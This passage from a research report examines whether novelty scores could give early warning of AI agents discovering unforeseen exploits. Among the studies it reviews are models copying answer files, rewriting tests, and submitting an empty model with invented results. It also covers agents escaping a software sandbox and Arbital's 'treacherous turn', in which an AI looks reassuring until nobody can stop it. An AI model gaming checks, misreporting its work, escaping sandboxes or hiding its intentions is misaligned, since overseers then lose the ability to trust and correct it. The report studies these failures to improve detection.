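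The strongest support comes from Thaman's experiment, which ran the same models in the usual environment and in one with protected files and stricter checks. The stricter environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 to 82.8 percent). A novelty score from ordinary chats would not reflect this difference, because it stays the same whatever job the model does next. In one job, o3 had to retrieve certain records from a large log. In the usual environment, it listed the folder, found a file containing the answers, and copied them in two steps instead of the roughly eight an honest solution takes. When it could not reach that file, it did the job honestly.

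A novelty score is more useful when different models face the same task. In Thaman's usual environment, exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent although the loopholes were identical, so something about the models mattered. Thaman points to training, because the models that relied most on RL for reasoning had higher rates than others from the same company. Outsiders seldom know how a company trained its models, so they could use a novelty score as a rough substitute for that information. But the score could mislead them if RL made a model's chats more uniform while raising its exploit rate, because models with low scores would then be more likely to exploit loopholes.

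### Someone still has to find the loophole

In the made-up example, the exploit starts at one attempt in 1,000, a figure the formula assumes rather than explains. Overwriting the answers is a familiar trick, so a coding agent may well try it now and then. A trick that nobody has thought of might start at one in a billion, and training would then probably never reinforce it, just as the biased grader never received any polite closings to reward. A more inventive system might try such tricks more often, in which case originality would affect the result through the starting value of $p$.

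Tests with planted loopholes are badly suited to detecting unanticipated exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues specified every exploit before running any models, and in one setting the prompt names the wrong answer that scores best. They chose exploits that take little skill so that they could compare strong and weak models, and they acknowledge that this may miss more complex ones. Their suite measures whether a model will use an easy loophole already known to its designers, so its results could be accurate and still reveal little about how models find new ones.

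Thaman did not plant weaknesses, but the automatic classifier uses fixed rules to detect six categories of exploit, and Thaman warns that it may miss new strategies. The 0.8 percent that remained in the stricter environment is therefore a lower bound, and any missed cases would be the new strategies most relevant to this report.

The NetHack agent that used hallucination to get to the Oracle is harder for this view to explain than the agents that stayed on the early levels. Its exploit took several steps in the right order, and earlier algorithms had missed it in the same environment. A defender of the view can attribute the difference to the agent's new training method. But if "training method" covers everything that makes one system search better than another, it also covers inventiveness, and the claim that inventiveness adds nothing becomes almost impossible to refute.

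Models can also differ in how readily they pick up exploits under the same kind of training. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under RL, Qwen models learned to reward-hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. When the researchers instead trained models on examples to imitate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The effect of asking suggests that the Qwen models learned slowly under RL more because they weren't looking for hacks than because they couldn't think of any.

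A search process can find an unexpected loophole without understanding the task. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. They left out the capacitors that normally set the rhythm. Evolution produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which looked steady enough during the test's two-millisecond sample. The score gave some credit for any measurable signal, even noise, so small random changes could gradually raise the score until they produced the radio.

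Blind trial and error is much less likely to find an exploit that needs several steps when the early ones earn nothing. If each of five steps has a 1-in-10 chance, all five succeed once in 100,000 attempts. A language model can shorten that search by reading. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and test a small prediction model. It opened the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never loaded the finished model. It then submitted an empty model file along with plausible invented results. Any competent programmer who read the code could have spotted the gap. Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach, or flagging every run that opens it, would guard against this kind of exploit better than measuring how unusual the agent's conversation is.

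## The view that new strategies appear in steps that small signs do not announce

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could pass off an empty model file only because it could read the program that checked its work. A weaker model that couldn't follow the code would never have tried this, and watching it for longer wouldn't have revealed the flaw in the checking program. People who doubt that small signs come first think this is the normal case. In their view, a new strategy becomes possible when a system gains an ability or a wider set of options, and until then its behaviour gives no sign of the strategy.

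### A best option that nobody considered

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple version of the argument in *Unforeseen maximum*. A designer chooses a goal $U$ for a system. Among the options the designer can think of, $\pi_1$ scores highest on $U$, and it is also good by the designer's own values, $V$. But the system searches a larger set of options and finds $\pi_0$, which scores higher on $U$ and far lower on $V$.

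His example is a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing what it senses, which means finding ever shorter descriptions of the data. Schmidhuber expected such a system to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would gain more compression by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and could then be compressed to almost nothing.

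Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page from a website of explanations about AI, applies the same reasoning to testing. Let $\Pi_1$ be the options open to a system during development and $\Pi_2$ the wider set it has later. In simplified form, the trouble arises when

$$\pi_1=\underset{\pi\in\Pi_1}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi],\qquad \pi_0=\underset{\pi\in\Pi_2}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi],\qquad \mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi_0]\ll\mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi_1].$$

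Here "argmax" means the option with the highest expected score. The goal $U$ stays the same, and only the set of options changes. If two systems rank everything in $\Pi_1$ identically but disagree about one option outside it, they will behave identically throughout development, so no score computed from that behaviour can tell them apart.

Arbital compares development and later use to two barrels. Random draws from one barrel support firm statistical conclusions about that barrel, but they are informative about the other barrel only if the two are alike. Arbital acknowledges that the two are sometimes alike.

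The illustration given for this view includes an early sign. Programmers train an AI to produce smiles, which at first it can do only by performing its tasks well. Once it controls some simple robots, it discovers tickling, and the programmers patch that behaviour. Later it works out that heroin would produce more of what it counts as happiness. The tickling was a warning that the goal was wrong, but it didn't indicate that the AI would turn to heroin. Yudkowsky expects a blocked strategy to be followed by a similar one, so even on this view an earlier exploit can be informative. In the story, the AI also remembers the patch and behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it, which Arbital calls a "treacherous turn". A novelty score would then be low because the system was choosing to look ordinary.

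This argument shows that a new strategy can appear in a step without warning, but it assumes a system that reliably finds the best available option. Trained agents find strategies by chance and adopt them gradually, so experiments are needed to determine how often such steps occur.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-documented case of strategies appearing one after another. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version, in which one to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

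A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far from the play area receives −10. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

Both teams learned by playing each other. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* adds which strategies the researchers had expected.

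| Stage | Games played before it appeared | Strategy | The researchers' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Predicted |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | Predicted |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers climb into the forts by ramp | Not surprised |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | Not surprised, and thought it was the last |
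| 5 | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | Surprised |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock every box before building | Surprised that there was another stage |

Baker and colleagues tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures changed as each strategy took hold. For example, box movement during the hiders' head start rose as hiders learned to build forts, and ramp movement rose as seekers learned to climb. The measures are therefore useful for identifying the current stage but poor at predicting the next one.

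Other clues were better, and they differed from stage to stage. Before the forts, the clue was in the rules, which gave hiders lockable boxes and a head start. Before the ramp climbing, the clue was the forts, which made chasing pointless for the seekers while two ramps stood unused. The hiders' two defences were the easiest to foresee, since each answered a strategy that had already taken over the game, which is a large sign rather than a small one.

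No such sign came before box riding. For 270 million games after the hiders began locking the ramps, no new strategy appeared, and someone tracking the number of locked ramps would have thought that the seekers had lost their only tool. Even when box riding appeared, box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly. Box riding worked because the simulation let agents move themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and carry it along. Someone could have found this by testing the physics. OpenAI concedes that it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies.

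Some seeker must have ridden a box by accident before training could reinforce it, so there were early signs, but nobody was counting them. Researchers have since tried to use such signs in other settings to predict when a new strategy will appear.

The team also briefly retrained agents from each stage on separate tests of memory and skill. On a task that required returning to a starting point, performance improved with every stage, and agents from stage 6 did 20 percent better than those from stage 1. Agents from stage 1 were by far the best at counting hidden objects, an ability that agents from later stages had lost. Scores for building and placing boxes were barely related to the stage, although the later strategies required moving boxes, and none of the tests would have pointed to box riding in particular.

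One comparison comes close to a direct test of whether wider options open up new strategies. With one agent on each team and seven boxes of fixed shape, agents in an arena without walls went through only two stages. The hiders learned to run away and to use boxes as movable shields. When the researchers added random walls and changed nothing else, agents went through all six. A developer who had studied only the open arena would have seen no forts, and so no reason for anyone to climb into one. (The researchers trained new agents for each arena, so this was not one agent moving from a narrow setting to a wide one.)

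In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

The hide-and-seek agents surprised people without doing any harm, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied harmful surprises in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and measured performance on a "true" reward that the agents never received. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

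With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as agents got larger. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic task, the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depended on commuting time. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the slip road never got to work. Of the five cases, only insulin dosing showed no sudden change, though larger networks did spend more on insulin to reduce risk.

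Early checks would mostly have suggested that the flawed reward was a decent stand-in for the goal. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed and true rewards within the first 1 percent of training and again when the agent was at its best. The correlation was positive in most cases, and higher early on.

The jumps are less certain than the falls. Each point on these curves is a separately trained network, and the collection the researchers later released has only 10 to 23 networks per task, so a steep but gradual change between two neighbouring sizes would look like a step.

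Pan and colleagues write that such transitions come with "little prior warning", and they propose detecting them instead. Their detectors compare an unknown agent with a trusted one, usually a smaller network that people have checked. At regular intervals, the detector measures how differently the trusted agent would have acted in the same situation, then takes either the mean or the range of these differences. The result is effectively a novelty score, with the trusted agent's behaviour as the reference. The percentages below are the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic agent above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50 percent is guessing. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

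| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic agents | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured on part of the road | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
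| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and nobody could have known beforehand which detector would work on which task. The mean-based scores were nearly useless for the slip-road trick. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of problems it catches. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first task, but flagging all ten agents would give the same score.

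These conditions are also easier than those a forecaster would face. The researchers tested the detectors on the same task where the agents misbehaved, after the change had happened, and one researcher had removed the ambiguous cases. An early warning would require networks just below the critical size to already score higher than smaller ones, and nobody checked whether they did.

### Whether the jumps are in the scoring

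A similar claim about language models led to a long dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps in ability came mostly from how researchers scored the models.

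Suppose a task needs $L$ correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{chance of a fully correct answer}\approx p^{L},\qquad \text{average number of errors}\approx L(1-p).$$

The same arithmetic applies to an agent whose plan needs ten steps to go right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps failed out of 10 | Chance that all ten succeed |
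|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone who counts failed steps sees steady progress. Someone who records only complete successes sees almost nothing and then a sudden ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. It also shrank when they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, enough to detect that the small models were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

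Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and found the same tipping point on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures as with accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. When tested on adding longer numbers, the models fell into a good group and a bad group, even under a continuous error score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some but not all reported jumps.

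The slip-road trick is hard to dismiss as an artefact of this kind, because the true reward was continuous and still fell sharply. Box riding could more easily be an artefact, because "the seekers surf" is an all-or-nothing description. The number of seconds seekers spent moving on top of boxes might have risen smoothly.

But that count shows the problem with relying on finer scoring for warnings. Developers can count wrong digits only if they know the right answer, and they can count seconds on a moving box only if someone has thought of riding boxes. Finer scoring can make a known ability predictable, but it doesn't help a developer choose which of countless quantities to plot for a strategy nobody has imagined. A general novelty score is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to specify the strategy, but Pan's detectors show that such a score can be unreliable even on the task in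 question.

Measurements inside a model have the same problem. In *grokking*, a small network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets them right. Researchers who analysed networks trained on modular (clock-style) addition found that the general method had been forming gradually while performance on new examples was still poor, so there was an early sign inside the network but not in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and only then apply them to earlier points in training. They also caution that no one has shown that the numerical findings carry over to the training of large language models.

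### Abrupt change in recent agents

Experiments with current agents show steps of several kinds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play the word-guessing game Wordle in a setting where they could find the hidden solution. Each run had ten games, and the model remembered the earlier ones. Three models, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games before they discovered the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The discovery came at different points in different runs, so an average over each model's 20 runs would rise gradually even though a single run changes abruptly. This is the opposite of the problem Schaeffer warned about, in which a score makes gradual change look abrupt.

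Training runs can be less orderly. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learned to write code in an environment where they could also rewrite the tests. For about the first ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests but usually failed, because their programs could not pass the tests they had written. They then turned to honest solutions until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting tests in a different way that worked.

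This counts against the strong form of the view, since frequent, clumsy attempts preceded the successful exploit. But a developer could have missed them by inspecting the model only at step 20, when it had apparently given up cheating. The researchers suspect that this honest phase taught the model what a passing answer looks like.

Comparisons between models can also show a step. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides an attack on a piece of software into successive stages and records how far each agent gets. Four of the nine agents could trigger a flaw but rarely turned it into a basic tool for an attack. Another four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, built that tool but could not escape the software's protective sandbox. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not stall at either point. It escaped the sandbox in 21 cases and completed the attack in 18 of them.

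Results from the other eight agents would not have shown when a model would complete every stage. They did show which stage was holding each agent back, which a pass-or-fail test would not have shown. The designers could provide that detail because they already knew the route an attacker would take.

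## Whether novelty scores detect new ideas

Researchers can compute a novelty score without knowing in advance how an agent will arrive at a new strategy. But they have to choose which features of behaviour to record, and that choice largely determines what the score can detect.

### Distance from earlier behaviour

A widely used formula comes from *novelty search*, a method that rewards programs for behaving differently from their predecessors and ignores how well they do the task. The search keeps an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours on record:

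$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_k$ are those nearest neighbours, and the researcher chooses $k$ and the distance measure. Because the formula uses only the nearest neighbours, a behaviour that is far from average still gets a low score if several programs have already produced it.

In a made-up boat race like CoastRunners, with $k=2$, four ordinary boats each finish three laps. A fifth exploits the scoring by circling for points and finishes no laps.

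| Boat | Laps | Points | Novelty by laps | Novelty by points | Novelty by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 102 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 104 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 3 | 106 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Exploiting boat | 0 | 105 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |

When novelty is measured in laps, the exploiting boat is three laps from each of its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3, while every ordinary boat scores 0. When it is measured in points, the exploiting boat's nearest neighbours are C and D, each one point away, so its novelty is 1, the lowest of all. The boat therefore ranks as the most or the least novel depending on which measure the researcher uses.

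Recording both features doesn't fully solve the problem. The last column uses the straight-line distance between boats on a chart of laps against points, and the exploiting boat scores only slightly higher than boat A. If the game awarded ten times as many points for everything, the exploiting boat would drop back to last place, with a novelty of 10.4, while the others would score at least 15.2. To prevent this, the researcher would have to decide how many points should count as much as one lap, and someone who has never imagined a boat skipping the laps has little reason to consider that.

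The description of behaviour mattered a great deal when the inventors of novelty search evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. Rewarding robots for finishing near the goal solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in the dead ends. Rewarding them for finishing somewhere new solved it in 39 of 40. When the inventors described each robot by its distance from the goal instead of its position, robots in quite different places could count as the same, and success fell to 11 of 40. When they removed two outer walls, even the original description worked in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space.

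A related approach, *quality-diversity* search, looks for many solutions that are good in different ways. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes one such algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, with, for example, one cell for tall, heavy robots and another for tall, light ones. The algorithm places some random designs in the grid. Then it repeatedly picks a design, alters a copy at random, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy goes in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the design already there, which it replaces.

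A design that lands in an empty cell is new in a yes-or-no sense. The six-legged robot's elbow walk was found in a similar way. But an unforeseen strategy can also be lost if it shares a cell with a higher-scoring design. If the boats' only feature were points in bands of ten, all five would share one cell, and boat D, with 106 points, would displace the exploiting boat, with 105. Adding laps as a feature would give the exploit its own cell.

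### Measures for text and code

Chats and computer programs have no laps to count, so researchers often use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, apply this to an agent's successive attempts at a problem. If $v_i$ is the embedding of attempt $i$, and "sim" is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, then

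$$\text{novelty}(i)=1-\max_{j<i}\ \operatorname{sim}(v_i,v_j).$$

This is the nearest-neighbour formula again with $k=1$. It gives the distance from the most similar earlier attempt.

Another measure is the share of concepts that have not appeared before. A language model lists between three and ten concepts for each attempt. If $C_i$ is the list for attempt $i$ and $\hat C_i$ contains every concept from earlier attempts, the score is

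$$\text{new-concept share}(i)=\frac{|C_i\setminus \hat C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose an attempt uses gradient boosting, cross-validation, feature engineering and model averaging, and earlier attempts used all but the last. Its score is 1/4. If the language model happens to write "k-fold validation" instead of "cross-validation", the score doubles to 1/2, even though the program is the same. Bhushan and colleagues warn about this kind of distortion. They also tried a version that gives each concept partial credit based on its distance from the nearest earlier concept.

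Other scores work on the wording itself. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the text has $N$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the ones before it, then

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\frac{1}{p_1}\cdot\frac{1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity measures something close to Boden's first kind of surprise, which is surprise at an unlikely event, such as an outsider winning the Derby. A string of random letters would get a very high score.

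The *Creativity Index* checks phrases against text from the web. For a given length $L$, it finds the share of a text's words, $U_L$, that do not belong to any matching phrase of $L$ or more words in the reference collection. It then adds up the shares for a range of lengths. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, use

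$$\text{CI}=\sum_{L=5}^{12}U_L,$$

with a reference collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. A familiar idea in fresh words will score high, and an original idea in stock phrases will score low.

Finally, researchers can ask a language model to judge novelty using written instructions instead of a formula. Bhushan and colleagues gave their judge a scale from 0 to 4. An attempt scores 0 for repeating an earlier approach with trivial changes, 1 for recombining earlier parts, 2 for adding something new within the same general approach, 3 for both recombining and adding, and 4 for recasting the problem. For example, adjusting a setting that controls the speed of learning scores 0, while switching for the first time from a single model to a combination of several scores 2.

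### New moves and new knowledge

In board games, the record of earlier behaviour can be nearly complete. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They counted a decision as novel if it had not occurred before in that history. After programs such as AlphaGo surpassed human players, the professionals' decisions improved, and the improvement was associated with greater novelty.

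Here a simple measure of novelty did track something valuable, but the players could learn from a strong program. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players with access to such a program improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. Access to better advice may therefore explain both the novelty and the improvement. Bad play can also raise a count of unrecorded moves, because almost every Go game eventually reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and a beginner's mistakes can lead there sooner than a professional's moves.

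A definition based on knowledge avoids that weakness. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses $M$ for a machine's knowledge and $H$ for human knowledge, which includes the concepts humans have and what those concepts enable them to do. The knowledge unique to the machine is the set difference $M-H$. The paper's example is Move 37. A beginner's blunder would not qualify, however rare, because it doesn't come from knowledge.

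This is much closer to what a developer wants to detect. But a researcher can't tell from a move on a board which concept produced it, and so has to look for the concept inside the machine. There is also no complete list of what humans know, so the researcher can't rule out every concept people already have.

### Agents in ten machine-learning competitions

Bhushan and colleagues ran the most relevant test of these measures, because they applied several of them to agents' work and compared the results with human judgement. They chose ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. The tasks included diagnosing cassava leaf diseases from photographs and grading school essays. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public solutions by human participants for comparison.

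The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 or on the smaller, openly available Qwen3-32B. Each run lasted up to eight hours and ten attempts. An attempt began with a new plan and ended when the code ran and earned a valid score, so failed versions along the way received no novelty score of their own. (A clumsy first try at an exploit would therefore leave little trace in the results.)

Three people with machine-learning experience rated 300 attempts on the 0-to-4 scale by how much each differed from everything earlier in the same run. The table shows how closely each automatic measure matched the order of their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

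| Measure | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Weakest of the five judges tried (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.54 |
| Distance from the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Distance from the average of the earlier attempts | 0.59 |
| Average distance from all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| New concepts, with partial credit | 0.54 |
| Share of concepts not seen before | 0.51 |
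| Links to similar attempts in a network | −0.33 |

The last measure came out negative because its value rises when an attempt resembles many earlier ones. The researchers also checked the GPT-5 judge for bias. Its errors did not depend on how long an attempt was or when it came in the run. Compared with another company's model, it was harsher on GPT-5's attempts than on Qwen's.

So automatic scores can detect when an agent changes its approach, at least in this setting. But the correlation of 0.73 could come mostly from distinguishing repeats from ordinary changes, which are the most common cases. An early warning depends on detecting rare, extreme changes, and the correlation provides little evidence that the scores can do that. The human labellers and the judge also used the same scale, so both would miss any novelty it fails to capture.

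The scale seems to miss some kinds of new behaviour. Bhushan and colleagues told the judge to summarise each attempt by a list of technical features, such as model type, training objective, input data columns and output processing. The list doesn't cover which files a program opens or whether it interferes with the grading. If an agent copied the answers from a file but kept the same model, a judge that followed the list closely could rate the attempt as routine, just as the exploiting boat looked ordinary when judged by its points.

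#### Novelty within a run

Attempts became less novel as runs went on, for people as well as for agents. Early in a run, the Qwen agent considered different approaches in about 75 percent of its written reasoning steps. By the end, this had dropped to about 25 percent, and most of the other steps were fine-tuning or fixing errors. A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore raise most of its alarms at the start of runs, whatever the agent was doing.

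Novelty was also barely correlated with success. From one attempt to the next, the correlation between the change in novelty and the change in performance was between −0.03 and 0.06 for the agents. For the human competitors it was −0.11, which is tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero. Performance is the competition score, scaled so that the organisers' sample entry is 0 and the best human result is 1. Bhushan and colleagues did not count exploits or surprises, so these correlations are direct evidence about whether novelty predicts better results, but only indirect evidence about whether it predicts unanticipated strategies.

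#### Distance from human solutions

To measure how new an agent's method was to the field, the researchers retrieved the most similar human solutions and asked GPT-5 to rate how much the method differed from all of them, again from 0 to 4. They did the same for medal-winning solutions that people had published after each competition ended.

| Solutions | Average novelty against the human record |
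|---|---|
| Human, bronze | 0.29 |
| Human, silver | 0.52 |
| Human, gold | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B agents (two frameworks) | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 agent | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different task | 2.39 |

Only GPT-5's solutions were clearly further from the human record than the gold medallists' were, and the Qwen results were statistically indistinguishable from the medallists'. But just 21 percent of GPT-5's runs reached medal level. The comparison also isn't entirely even. The medallists published after the competition, when they could draw on everything others had shared, so their solutions would probably resemble earlier ones. But the researchers compared the medallists' solutions only with those that already existed at the time, while they compared the agents' solutions with the whole collection.

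Among medal winners, more novel solutions tended to earn better medals. This relation may depend on all the medal winners being competent. Once people have filtered out the solutions that don't work, the remaining unusual ones are more likely to contain a good idea, but agents' attempts have not been filtered this way.

The bottom row of the table comes from a check on the measure. Bhushan and colleagues took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored them against the human solutions to a competition with a different type of data. These scored far higher than any agent did on its actual task, so the researchers conclude that the agents' novelty was related to the problem and not just random divergence. That is a fair inference, but the check also shows that a developer who sorted solutions by novelty would find those that are useless for the task at the top.

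The researchers also examined 92 attempts that scored very high on novelty and very low on performance. In 87 percent of them, the agent kept refining the same approach, usually with no gain. In one run on the cassava leaves, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt and then repeated the same accuracy six times in a row.

### Scores for creative writing and research ideas

The measures do worse without a set of earlier attempts for comparison. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected examples that people would regard as creative or uncreative in three areas. They paired film plots by people with plots by language models, unusual uses of everyday objects with conventional uses, and introductions from accepted research papers with introductions from rejected ones. A good measure should give the creative group a higher score in every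 row below.

| Examples (creative / uncreative) | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Language model as judge | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 2.69 / 2.02 | 0.447 / 0.421 |
| Uses of objects | 0.76 / 0.75 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 0.402 / 0.402 |
| Research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 2.84 / 2.85 | 0.420 / 0.435 |

None of the measures detects new ideas. The Creativity Index separates the film plots but not the other pairs, which fits its focus on wording. Lu and colleagues devised the measure in the last column to measure ideas more directly. A language model extracts the five most distinct concepts from a text, and the score is the average embedding distance between them. This measure did no better, although they tested it on only 30 creative and 30 uncreative examples in each area.

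They also scored summaries of the same films from three websites. One measure was the share of summaries with at least one common grammatical pattern, such as a sentence in which someone's life "takes a turn when" something happens. That share was 70 percent for Wikipedia, 85 percent for one of the other sites and 5 percent for the third, although the plots were the same. Such a score would differ greatly between two chatbots that had the same ideas but different writing styles.

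The judges were also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to assess 20 solutions three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times for only 40 percent of them. More than half of those verdicts were wrong. Asking whether a solution was unconventional, rather than conventional, produced contradictory answers in about a fifth of cases.

The labels may explain some of this failure. Conference acceptance is a rough guide to a paper's originality, even after Lu and colleagues matched the papers on soundness and presentation. The labels also treat every model-written plot as uncreative, which looks less safe than it did. In Lu and colleagues' own check, annotators found the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. But Tutone and colleagues asked readers to rate 100 stories by people from an online writing forum and 100 by newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude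 Sonnet 4.5, without revealing which was which. For creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 and the model stories 3.27, too close to tell apart.

The scores also matched human ratings poorly. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the Creativity Index and readers' ratings of creativity. Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with most of the readers' ratings, perhaps because people find very unpredictable text disjointed. The judge, an openly available language model, gave every model-written story full marks for creativity. Its ratings of how surprising the human-written stories were had almost no correlation with the readers' ratings (0.01). It also tended to rate stories as less novel when their wording was less predictable to it, so its ratings conflicted with its own predictions.

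These results come from particular judges, and newer ones may do better. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) presents a scoring framework that reliably captured novelty and diversity in the paper's own tests. The task given to the judges may also explain the failures. Bhushan and colleagues' judge compared each attempt with all earlier ones, using a scale with concrete examples, whereas Lu's and Tutone's judges rated how original a text was in general, without a specified standard of comparison. A useful score for micro-novelties in chat would probably need a fixed set of earlier answers to the same request.

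### Uniform chats and inventive agents

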